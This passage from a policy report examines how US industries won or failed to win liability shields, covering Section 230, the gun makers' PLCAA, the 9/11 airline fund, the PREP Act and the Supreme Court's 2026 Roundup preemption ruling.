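| Substitute compensation for victims | Payments without proof of fault | Strong | Inflation has eroded the fixed limits, and many claims take years |
| A triggering event | A surge in lawsuits, steep price rises and the 1984 shortage | Strong | Anger over Covid-19 vaccine requirements has helped the case for repeal |
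| The bill that carried the shield | Part of a large health package | Strong | The repeal bills stand alone |

In the state studies, Republican control was usually associated with limits on lawsuits, but Republicans are leading the effort to remove the limit that protects vaccine makers. Renée Gentry, who represents people with claims against the fund, noted that Democrats are normally friends of plaintiffs' lawyers, but described vaccines as a dangerous subject for anyone in Congress. She thought Congress was unlikely to abolish the fund.

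Vaccine makers' legal protection has survived for 40 years, partly because a shield is hard to repeal for the same reasons it is hard to pass. Opponents need majorities in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate, whereas the nuclear industry had to win a renewal each time its law expired. But the vaccine shield depends on a fund, the Vaccine Injury Table and recommendations that the executive branch runs, so a hostile health secretary can threaten it without a vote in Congress. Officials have much less power to weaken an immunity with no fund attached, like the one for gun makers.

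## Protection without compensation for internet platforms and gun makers

Congress gave internet platforms immunity from many lawsuits in 1996 and did the same for gun makers in 2005, but it created no fund for the injured in either case. One reason may be that both laws deal with harm that someone else does with the company's product, as when a user posts a lie or a criminal fires a gun. The victim can still sue that person, so members of Congress could say they had left the victim a remedy, even if that person was anonymous or unable to pay. That was harder to say about vaccines, because a child hurt by a properly made vaccine usually has no third party to sue.

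### How platforms got their immunity

In 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted messages accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel, and in 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy was the publisher of messages it had not written. The court relied on Prodigy's "editorial control", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. Prodigy screened posts with software and had "Board Leaders" who removed messages that broke its rules. (The accusation was not far-fetched. Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

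A federal court had earlier ruled in favour of CompuServe, a rival that did not review what appeared on its service. Together the rulings discouraged online services from moderating posts, because a service that removed some harmful posts risked having to pay damages for any it missed.

Representative Chris Cox, a Republican, called the Prodigy ruling "backward" and wrote an amendment with Ron Wyden, a Democrat, to reverse it. Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act instead made it a crime to show minors indecent material online, and Congress added it to a broad telecommunications bill, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The House adopted the Cox–Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4, and the final Telecommunications Act of 1996 contained both measures. A year later the Supreme Court struck down two of the indecency provisions, but the Cox–Wyden amendment, now known as Section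 230, stayed in force.

The main clause of Section 230, (c)(1), provides that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, list the exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. A company also remains liable for content it helps develop. Cox (2020), in *The Origins and Original Intent of Section 230*, described the law's basic principle as being that whoever creates illegal content is liable for it.

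### How courts made it broad

A lawsuit by Kenneth Zeran against America Online (AOL) established that Section 230 protects platforms even after someone tells them about a harmful post. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that mocked the victims. The advertisements gave Zeran's first name and phone number, though he had nothing to do with them. At one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued the company for negligence.

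Libel law has long been more lenient with booksellers than with publishers, holding a bookseller liable only if it knew, or should have known, that a book was defamatory. Zeran argued that AOL, like a bookseller with such knowledge, was liable once he had complained. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected this argument and held that Section 230 bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", including deciding whether to withdraw a post.

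The court worried that liability after a complaint would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about. Suppose a platform earns one cent from a post, and leaving it up after a complaint carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $50,000. The expected cost is $500, so the platform will delete the post whether or not it is true. The European Union nevertheless chose a rule close to the one Zeran wanted. A host there keeps its protection only if it acts quickly once it knows that content is illegal. Large platforms still operate in the EU, so they can survive under this rule, though it may lead them to remove some lawful speech.

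Other American courts followed the Zeran ruling. Rozenshtein (2023) argues in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* that many of the dominant readings differ substantially from what Congress intended, and Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar complaint in 2020. If they are right, much of platforms' protection came from judges rather than Congress.

### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

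In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit by three women who said traffickers had advertised them on the classified-ads site Backpage when they were minors. Congress responded in 2018 with FOSTA, which passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2. FOSTA lets victims sue a platform under federal trafficking law if the platform's own conduct broke the criminal ban on trafficking. It also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution.

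The exception has proved narrow. In a 2022 case against Reddit, another appeals court ruled that plaintiffs must show the platform itself knowingly benefited from taking part in trafficking, and that deliberately ignoring it is not enough. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had charged the new crime in just one case.

FOSTA changed what platforms were willing to host. Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including the parts that had nothing to do with trafficking, which is the overreaction the Zeran court had predicted. In a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, about a third of online sex workers reported more violence from clients after the law, and 72% reported more financial instability. But activists ran the survey, and it had no comparison group. The FBI also seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, so it is hard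 to separate the effects of the two events. It is even harder to judge whether trafficking fell, because nobody has a reliable count of the victims.

### From harmful posts to harmful design

Plaintiffs have made more progress by arguing that the platform's own design hurt them, though this argument failed at first. One man sued the dating app Grindr over its lack of safeguards after his former boyfriend impersonated him there and sent more than a thousand strangers to find him. He lost in 2019 because the court saw the claim as one about the boyfriend's posts.

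Two years later, the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash won the right to sue Snap, the owner of Snapchat. One of the boys had used a Snapchat filter that displayed the car's speed, and the parents alleged that users expected a reward for exceeding 100 miles an hour. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reasoned that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing other people's words. (Whether Section 230 covers what AI models write is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

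Thousands of suits over social-media addiction now rely on this distinction. The plaintiffs say that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap built features to keep children hooked. Meta argues, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, that the winning plaintiff in the first case was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform. This is a serious point, since a feed without content would addict nobody. But the same argument would apply to nearly every feature of a social network, because nearly all of them exist to deliver something that a user posted.

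The first social media addiction trials took place in 2026. More than 3,000 cases are grouped in a Los Angeles state court and a similar number in a federal court in Oakland (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). State governments have also sued.

| 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico against Meta | Jury penalty of $375 million; in August the judge added $567 million and ordered design changes |
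| March 25 | K.G.M., aged 20, against Meta and YouTube (Los Angeles) | $6 million; the trial judge upheld the verdict, and Meta appealed |
| July | Second Los Angeles test case | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; the plaintiff dropped the case against Meta |
| August 26 | States against Meta (Oakland) | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, with safety measures |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million |
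| October–November | Two teenagers against all four companies (Los Angeles) | Confidential settlements |

Most of this money goes to governments. Meta's largest settlement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, came a week into the trial. Even the full $17 billion would be only about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to a daily time limit for children, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. In New Mexico, the judge limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

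Under legal pressure, the companies made or accepted real changes to their products, but nobody yet knows whether those changes make teenagers healthier.

The companies may still win on Section 230. They asked the Ninth Circuit to stop some 2,400 federal suits, and in August it refused, ruling that the appeal came too early. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the judges never decided whether the law covers addictive design. They did hold that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses an early motion generally has to go through a trial before it can appeal.

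The law's defenders consider that a large loss. Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, includes one in which Mike Masnick argues that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. Early dismissal matters because a small forum may be unable to afford a trial that it would win.

The settlements have left the remaining cases hard to value. A single verdict is a poor guide to the 3,000 Los Angeles cases, which would total $18 billion if each were worth $6 million. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that when test cases settle, nobody gets the data they were meant to provide. Settlements also set no precedent. The next test will be a group of trials in lawsuits brought by school districts, starting in February 2027.

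### What the cities wanted from gun makers

Gun makers also faced many lawsuits, but these came before they had a liability shield. New Orleans sued them in October 1998 for selling guns without adequate safety devices. Two weeks later Chicago sued makers, distributors and dealers for $433 million, claiming they knowingly oversupplied suburban shops with guns that ended up in the city, where handguns were largely illegal. More than 30 cities and counties eventually brought similar suits. These local governments had an encouraging example in the litigation against tobacco companies, which agreed in November 1998 to pay 46 states more than $200 billion.

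The gun industry did better in court than tobacco had. Many judges dismissed the suits because the link between making a gun and a city's policing costs was too indirect. Louisiana's legislature ended the New Orleans case with a retroactive law, and by 2005 around 30 states had passed their own laws protecting the industry.

Under pressure from actual and threatened lawsuits, Smith & Wesson, the largest handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several local governments in March 2000. The company promised to add locks to its handguns, make them hard for small children to fire and spend 2% of its firearms revenue on technology that lets only an authorised user shoot. It also agreed to sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct, which included limits on bulk purchases. In return, the governments promised to drop their suits or not to bring any. Federal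 law did not require most of these measures, so the agreement is probably the best evidence of the concessions that lawsuits could have won from the industry.

It also shows how customers can undo that kind of pressure. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused the company of surrender, gun owners boycotted it, and sales fell sharply. In 2001 its British parent, which had paid more than $110 million for the company in 1987, sold it to a small maker of gun locks for $15 million plus its debts. The new owners put internal locks in revolvers but carried out little else of the agreement, and the Bush administration did not enforce it.

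No other large manufacturer signed the agreement. Customers' reaction to it had cost Smith & Wesson more than the lawsuits were likely to cost its competitors. A court ruling that bound every manufacturer would have spread the burden among them, and buyers could not have switched to one that was exempt.

### The 2005 Act

The House passed a federal shield in 2003, after the House Judiciary Committee's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2003) recommended it over some members' objections. In the Senate, opponents attached a renewal of the assault weapons ban and a rule on background checks at gun shows. The bill's supporters would not accept these provisions and voted it down, 90 to 8, in March 2004. Combining a shield with other provisions had helped internet platforms, but here opponents used the tactic to defeat the bill.

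Republicans gained four Senate seats that November. In 2005 the bill passed the Senate by 65 to 31 and the House by 283 to 144, according to Gun Owners of America's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act 101*. Several Senate Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Harry Reid. The Act required courts to dismiss the suits it covered, including pending ones. Congress also required dealers to supply a lock or secure storage device with each handgun, a much smaller concession than the ones Smith & Wesson had made.

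The Act bars suits over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. Cohen (2005), in *Limiting Tort Liability of Gun Manufacturers and Gun Sellers*, analysed its six exceptions, which allow:

| Exception | Main limit |
|---|---|
| A suit against someone who supplied a gun knowing it would be used in a crime | A court must first have convicted the supplier |
| A suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence based on breaking a safety law | Covers sellers, so it seldom reaches a manufacturer |
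| A suit over a knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns | The violation must have caused the harm |
| A suit for breach of contract or warranty | Of little use to a victim who bought nothing |
| A suit over a defect in design or manufacture | Does not apply if firing the gun was a deliberate criminal act |
| A case that the U.S. Attorney General brings under federal gun laws | Victims cannot bring it |

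### Fitting a case into an exception

Lawyers call the third exception the predicate exception because the suit must be based on a violation of another law. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used it against Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting. They argued that Remington violated Connecticut's general law against unfair trade practices by promoting the rifle in advertisements for assaults on other people. In 2019, the state's supreme court let that claim proceed by a vote of four to three and dismissed most of the families' other claims.

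In 2022, nine families settled with Remington for $73 million. The company had been through bankruptcy twice, so its insurers paid the whole amount. No jury decided whether advertising had influenced the gunman, which would have been hard to prove.

Other courts read the exception more narrowly. In 2008 a federal appeals court stopped New York City's suit because the state nuisance law behind it was not clearly about guns. So in 2021 the state legislature passed a nuisance law specifically about guns. It requires the industry to use reasonable safeguards against theft, trafficking and "straw purchasers", who buy guns for someone else, and lets officials and members of the public sue, as Insurance Journal reported. Several states passed similar laws.

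The industry objects that this defeats the Act, since a state can restore the old lawsuits by writing their theory into a statute. That argument is difficult to make because Congress chose to include state laws in the exception. On June 15, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge to New York's law. The denial suggests that states still have room to legislate, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James*. But the lower court had ruled only that the law was not invalid in all its uses, so manufacturers can still raise the Act against particular suits. An appeals court also revived a challenge to New Jersey's law in September, without deciding whether that law is valid (Janoski, 2026, *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*).

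The Mexican government also tried to use the predicate exception when it sued Smith & Wesson and other companies in 2021, alleging that they aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were arming drug cartels. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies helped bring about, and failing to police dealers does not amount to aiding their crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) treats the ruling as recognizing the industry's immunity. The ruling leaves New York's approach largely intact, because when a law requires safeguards, failing to use them is itself a violation.

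Plaintiffs have also looked for products outside the Act. In October 2026 a judge ruled that it does not cover magazines, which hold a gun's ammunition (Knighton, 2026, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*). Members of Congress had introduced two bills in June to clarify the industry's protection, S. 4775 and H.R. 9298 (GovInfo, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*).

### What the shields did to safety

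The nuclear and vaccine shields left a federal regulator in charge of safety, but guns have no such regulator. Congress excluded firearms when it set up federal regulation of consumer products in 1972, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot order a gun recall. A few states, such as California and Massachusetts, set their own design standards for guns.

Lawsuits over accidents therefore matter more, and the Act still allows many of them. In 2024, two juries awarded a total of about $13 million to owners who had said their Sig Sauer P320 pistols fired without a deliberate pull of the trigger. New Hampshire, where Sig Sauer is based, responded the next year by shielding gun makers from claims that a gun should have had certain safety features, including an external safety.

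The exception for defects has a large gap, because it can exclude unintended killings. In 2001 a 13-year-old boy in Illinois took the magazine out of his father's Beretta pistol, assumed the gun was unloaded and killed his friend with the round left in the chamber. The friend's parents argued that the pistol should have been unable to fire without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the Act barred their claim against Beretta because the boy's act was still a crime.

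The Government Accountability Office estimated in 1991, based on only 107 deaths, that a childproof safety and an indicator that a gun is loaded could together prevent 31% of accidental shooting deaths. With about 500 such deaths a year now, the same share would be roughly 155 lives. But accidents are only about 1% of American gun deaths. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all the rest, and they depend more on who can get and fire a gun, which the cities' demands about dealers and authorised-user technology addressed.

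Good estimates of the Act's effect on deaths or gun design are hard to find and would be hard to produce. The Act took effect everywhere at once, when around 30 states already had similar laws, and manufacturers sell the same models nationwide. The Smith & Wesson agreement gives some idea of what the Act may have prevented, but the company abandoned most of it four years before Congress acted.

It is unclear whether Section 230 has made platforms more or less careful. It removed liability for moderating posts, which should encourage moderation, but also for leaving harmful posts up, which should discourage it. Meta said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on it. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on speech. Section 230's wording barely changed in that time, so these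 changes must have had other causes, such as pressure from advertisers, politicians and foreign regulators. Spending is also a poor measure of safety, since a platform can hire thousands of moderators while keeping a design that encourages harmful posts.

### Speech, beer and cars

Defenders of Section 230 point out that a platform has little reason to defend a stranger's post in court. They expect that without the shield, platforms would remove accurate complaints about powerful people along with the libel. ITIF's *Overview of Section 230* (2021) adds that the law does not shield services from liability for federal crimes, copyright violations or sex trafficking.

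Critics want platforms to face the same law as other businesses. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that Section 230 blocked ordinary negligence and product-liability law for three decades. The 2021 Snapchat ruling makes that an overstatement, but it accurately describes what happened to Zeran. The speech argument for immunity is strongest in suits like his, which would make a platform judge whether a post is true. It is much weaker in suits over a speed filter or a notification sent during a maths lesson, because a company can change those features without deleting users' posts.

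The gun industry mainly argues that a manufacturer should not be liable for a crime committed with a lawful product that worked as intended. In the Miami Herald, the industry's side compared such suits to blaming Anheuser-Busch and Ford for drunk driving. *Dispelling the Myths* (2021), a fact sheet from the NSSF, the industry's trade association, quotes a supporter of the Act who called it "very narrowly tailored" to let suits against bad actors proceed.

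Supporters of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act compare suing a gun maker over a shooting to suing a carmaker over a drunk driver's crash. The comparison is fair if the manufacturer only made the gun. But the cities that sued accused manufacturers of distributing guns carelessly, which is closer to the claim that most states let crash victims bring against a bar that served an obviously drunk customer. Courts were also already dismissing many weak suits under ordinary tort law. Supporters reply that the cost of defending dozens of suits can ruin a company even if it wins them. That is possible, particularly for small manufacturers, but requiring unsuccessful plaintiffs to pay the winner's legal costs would have addressed the problem more directly.

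### Platforms and guns on the six features

| Feature | Internet platforms in 1996 | Gun makers in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| A credible threat to stop supplying | Weak. Services were growing, and the likelier threat was that they would stop moderating | Moderate. Companies complained of legal costs but kept selling, and were winning most cases |
| Benefits the state itself wants | Moderate. Congress wanted a growing internet and private filtering of material unsuitable for children | Moderate. The armed forces and police buy guns, and the Defense Department supported the bill |
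| The strength of organised opponents | Weak. Few people had sued, and lawyers had little income to protect | Strong. Cities, gun-control groups and trial lawyers opposed it |
| Substitute compensation for victims | None | None |
| A triggering event | Strong. The Prodigy ruling came months before the House vote | Strong. Dozens of cities had sued, and one manufacturer had given in |
| The bill that carried the shield | Strong. A short amendment in a huge telecommunications bill | Weak. A separate bill that had failed the year before |

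Internet platforms fit the idea that an industry with weak opponents does not need to offer compensation, because they won their liability shield before most of the people it would affect had been online.

Gun makers do not fit the pattern these six features describe. They conceded almost nothing, even though they had determined opponents, a separate bill and only a moderate threat to leave the market. But they had millions of customers who would vote on the issue, which the six features do not cover. Unlike the public in the usual account of lobbying, gun owners noticed the bill, and the NRA could tell them how each member of Congress had voted. Many saw the lawsuits as an attack on their right to own guns, so they gave the industry a kind of support that makers of reactors and vaccines never had.

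## Emergency shields, and the bids Congress refused

Airlines won a liability shield eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, while gun makers needed seven years and the support of millions of voters to win theirs. Security companies and makers of emergency medicines later benefited from the same sense of urgency, but employers who asked Congress for protection during the Covid-19 pandemic did not get it. Several other industries also failed, and comparing them with the winners is the best available way to test explanations for why the winners succeeded.

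### Eleven days in September

The four hijacked planes carried about $7 billion of liability insurance, while early estimates put the losses at $40 billion. United and American Airlines could not have paid the difference. The government had also grounded all passenger flights, which cost the industry about $330 million a day, and insurers were threatening to withdraw, from September 26, the liability cover that airlines needed to fly.

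*Procedural Design and Terror Victim Compensation* (Alexander, 2003) describes how Congress responded. The airlines' trade association asked for complete immunity for deaths and damage on the ground, arguing that nobody would lend to companies facing such claims. The first bill, from September 14, capped the airlines' liability at their insurance and offered victims nothing. House Democrats, whose leaders had met the trial lawyers' association, insisted on a fund for victims. The Senate passed the compromise by 96 votes to 1 and the House by 356 to 54, after about an hour of debate in each chamber. President Bush signed it on September 22.

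Families could take money from this no-fault fund or sue, but not both. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002) warned that those who sued might have to race each other to recover money before the airlines' insurance ran out. The fund had to be generous because it was meant to keep people from suing. It had no overall spending limit, and by early 2004 its average payment for a death was about $1.8 million. According to the ABA Journal, it received 2,880 of 2,973 possible death claims and paid out some $7 billion in 33 months. *Compensating the Victims of 9/11* (Dixon and Stern, 2004) found that nobody had yet won compensation through the courts.

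This time the trial lawyers' association called for a moratorium on lawsuits, and more than 1,000 lawyers represented claimants without charge.

The cap came after the attacks, so it cannot have made airlines careless beforehand. A separate clause might have affected their later conduct. For attacks in the following 180 days, the government could take over an airline's liability to people on the ground above $100 million, and Congress later extended that period through 2003. But federal officers took over passenger screening in the same period, so airlines had less control over the risk of another attack.

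Capping one defendant's liability encourages plaintiffs to look for others. Within two months, Congress had given the same protection to aircraft makers, airports and the owners of the World Trade Center. Airport security firms got it a year later.

The fund excluded rescue and cleanup workers who reached the site more than 96 hours after the crashes, many of whom later became ill from the dust. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, and the reopened fund has since paid out more than the original.

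### Protection for security technology

After the attacks, governments wanted to buy equipment such as bomb detectors, but suppliers hesitated. American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* explains that insurers had excluded terrorism from their policies, and that the legal defence available to government contractors was slow and expensive. Federal agencies began promising to indemnify suppliers, but the White House budget office restricted these promises in January 2002 because they could cost the Treasury money, whereas a liability shield would not.

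Congress included the SAFETY Act in the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. President Bush signed that law on November 25, 2002, just over 14 months after the September 11 attacks. FindLaw's *The SAFETY Act of 2002* questioned how serious the insurance problem was, since many companies seemed to be finding coverage.

The Act at least requires officials to consider that question. When a company applies, the department assesses whether its technology works and whether the company would probably withhold it without protection. Other industries only had to persuade legislators that they might stop selling. If the department approves the technology, it decides how much insurance the company must carry, which also caps the company's liability for an attack. A higher level of approval, called certification, gives the company a defence that plaintiffs can defeat only by proving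 fraud or willful misconduct in its application.

No court had tested these protections by December 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The best chance to test them came after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the site, asked federal courts to rule that it owed victims nothing because its security contractor had certification. After a public outcry, MGM settled for up to $800 million, and no judge ruled on the argument.

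The same 2002 law contained other shields, including one for makers of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative that some parents blamed for autism. Several senators objected once they noticed the provision, and Congress repealed it within three months.

### The PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, was a response to the threat of a flu pandemic. In early November 2005, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for one, because officials feared that a bird flu called H5N1 would start spreading between people. Drug companies wanted protection from lawsuits over the vaccines and treatments. Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, argued that they would not develop these products without that protection.

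House and Senate negotiators had agreed to leave a liability shield out of that year's defence spending bill. According to Representative David Obey, a Democrat, in the Congressional Record (2005), Frist had more than 40 pages added to the bill about four hours after the negotiators finished, with the Speaker's support but without a vote by the negotiators. To vote against the addition, members would have had to vote against money for troops in wartime. The bill passed the House by 308 to 106 and the Senate by 93 to 0, and Bush signed it on December 30, about eight weeks after his request. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later used a biotechnology trade association's internal emails to argue that Frist's office had deferred to the industry.

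The shield takes effect when the health secretary declares an actual or possible emergency, and no court can review that decision. People can then sue over a covered product only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation* (Liu 2010) describes how narrow this exception is. A plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant intended a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and ignored an obvious risk that would probably outweigh the benefit. Even then, a manufacturer is not liable if the conduct was subject to federal drug regulation and officials took no enforcement action. In the economic model, liability is useful partly because regulators miss things, but under this shield a regulator's failure to act also protects the company from the lawsuit.

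Frist called the law a reasonable balance because it created a compensation fund. CIDRAP News' *Pandemic funding, liability shield clear Congress* (2005) reported that Congress had put no money in the fund. Senator Edward Kennedy and two other Democrats called the shield "a Christmas present to the drug industry".

The health department applied the Act to Covid-19 from February 2020. Companies developed vaccines within a year, but the government had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so it is hard to tell how much the shield contributed. Manufacturers did seem to care about liability. European governments had no equivalent law and agreed in their purchase contracts to cover some of the companies' potential damages.

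People who believe a Covid-19 product injured them can apply to HRSA, an agency in the health department, for compensation. The table gives the results as of June 1, 2026, from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| Covid-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Awaiting a decision | 6,745 |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 2,944 |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,633 |
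| Denied: insufficient proof or no covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 |
| Found eligible | 109 (60 paid so far) |
| Total | 14,152 |

Only 1.5% of the decided claims succeeded. Vaccination was so common that many unrelated illnesses followed it by chance, so the people whose claims were denied had not necessarily been injured by a vaccine. But about three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or late filing. Officials judged 1,566 claims on the evidence, and 7% of those succeeded.

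Of the claims decided under the childhood vaccine fund, 48% were found eligible, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Under the emergency programme, health officials decide claims, and claimants have one year to apply, need stronger proof than under the childhood fund and cannot appeal to a court. The programme does not cover lawyers' fees and has no list of presumed injuries for Covid-19 vaccines. KFF found that about three-quarters of the emergency programme's payments were below $10,000, although one reached $5.9 million. Bills to move Covid-19 vaccines to the childhood fund have stalled, and the vaccines' liability shield lasts until the end of 2029.

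### A shield with an end date

Computer companies also won liability protection before their emergency, but on much narrower terms. Many older systems stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies feared many lawsuits, and President Clinton signed the Y2K Act in July 1999.

The Y2K Act required customers to give a company 30 days to respond to a complaint before suing, and another 60 days to make repairs if it offered them. The Act also limited punitive damages against small businesses and generally stopped plaintiffs from collecting one defendant's share of the damages from another. It covered only failures before 2003 and did not apply to claims for death or personal injury. Clinton had threatened to veto an earlier version that protected companies more. The compromise passed by 404 to 24 in the House and 81 to 18 in the Senate. The Act was hardly tested because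 few systems failed. Its waiting period is a rare example of a liability shield that rewards a company for fixing the problem.

### Five refusals

In 1996, manufacturers came close to winning limits on lawsuits over nearly all products. Their bill would have generally capped punitive damages at the larger of $250,000 or twice the compensatory damages, and ended liability for many durable goods after 15 years. It offered victims nothing in return. President Clinton vetoed it, objecting that it overrode state laws that helped consumers while leaving in place those that helped companies. The House voted 258 to 163 to override the veto, 23 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

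One part of that bill protected suppliers of materials for medical implants. DuPont, for example, had spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself in lawsuits over jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of its Teflon. Some suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers. Congress passed that part on its own in 1998. The suppliers' threat to stop selling was believable and few groups opposed protecting them, while the wider bill gave trial lawyers a reason to fight it.

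Tobacco companies offered far more in 1997, when they agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept restrictions on advertising. In return, they wanted Congress to ban class actions and punitive damages over their past conduct and to cap yearly payments to people who sued. Most of the money would have gone to governments rather than to smokers. Public-health leaders opposed the protection, and a Senate bill raised the payment to at least $516 billion. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill. In May 1998 the Senate voted 61 to 37 against dropping an amendment that would remove the remaining liability cap. The bill died a month later, when supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

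Makers of MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted drinking water, could reasonably complain about being sued, because Congress had required cleaner-burning petrol in 1990 and MTBE was one of the main ways to make it. In a large energy bill, their allies in the House included a ban on claims that MTBE was a defective product. The ban would have cancelled New Hampshire's new lawsuit, and both of that state's Republican senators helped block the bill in November 2003, when supporters got only 57 votes. In 2005 the House voted 219 to 213 to keep the provision. House negotiators then offered a cleanup fund of about $11 billion, but senators refused. The final bill left out the provision but renewed the nuclear industry's liability cap. New Hampshire later won $236 million from ExxonMobil.

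The asbestos bill of 2006 offered victims the most. Companies and insurers would have paid $140 billion into a no-fault fund that replaced lawsuits and paid up to $1.1 million to each person with mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Asbestos claims had bankrupted dozens of companies, and many companies were eager for a deal. Trial lawyers opposed the bill, as did companies that expected to pay more into the fund than they would lose in court. Some Republicans feared that taxpayers would have to rescue the fund if it ran short. They raised a budget objection, and the vote to overrule it was 58 to 41, two short of the 60 required.

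In 2020, employers, hospitals and universities asked for protection from lawsuits by people who caught Covid-19 on their premises. The Senate Republican bill would have required plaintiffs to prove gross negligence or willful misconduct, and offered no compensation. Republican leaders refused for months to pass a relief package without the shield, while Democrats and unions argued that it would make workplaces less safe. In September, the Senate voted 52 to 47 for a package containing the shield, short of the 60 votes it needed. In December, Congress passed $900 billion of relief without it. By then, many states had passed similar shields, which gave employers much of what they wanted.

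### Pesticide makers win in court instead

When the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, it inherited lawsuits claiming that Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup caused cancer. Bayer has since spent more than $10 billion on settlements and verdicts. In 2025 it warned that it might stop selling glyphosate, Roundup's main ingredient, to American farmers.

Bayer and farm groups asked states to treat a federally approved label as an adequate warning. North Dakota and Georgia passed such laws in 2025, while similar bills failed in Iowa, Missouri and Florida. In Congress, supporters put related language into a House spending bill for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but negotiators dropped it in January 2026. The "Make America Healthy Again" movement, which supports Health Secretary Kennedy, was an unusual ally of environmental groups and trial lawyers in opposing these measures. An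 April poll found that nearly seven in ten people favoured tighter limits on pesticide use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026).

The Supreme Court then gave Bayer most of the protection that Congress had not granted. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned of the risk. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The EPA has consistently found that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer and has never required a warning, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

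On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Hjelmaas explains the disagreement in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a manufacturer may use only the label the EPA has approved, so that label is the federal requirement, and a jury that demands a cancer warning adds to it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the federal requirement was the law's general ban on inadequate labels, which Missouri's rule merely repeated. She pointed out that under the same law, registration is no defence to a charge of mislabelling. Kavanaugh answered that this provision applies only to the EPA's own enforcement.

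The majority expected the EPA to deal with new evidence, since manufacturers must report risks to the agency and citizens can petition it. But if the EPA is slow to act, a company that learns of a danger has less to fear from juries than before.

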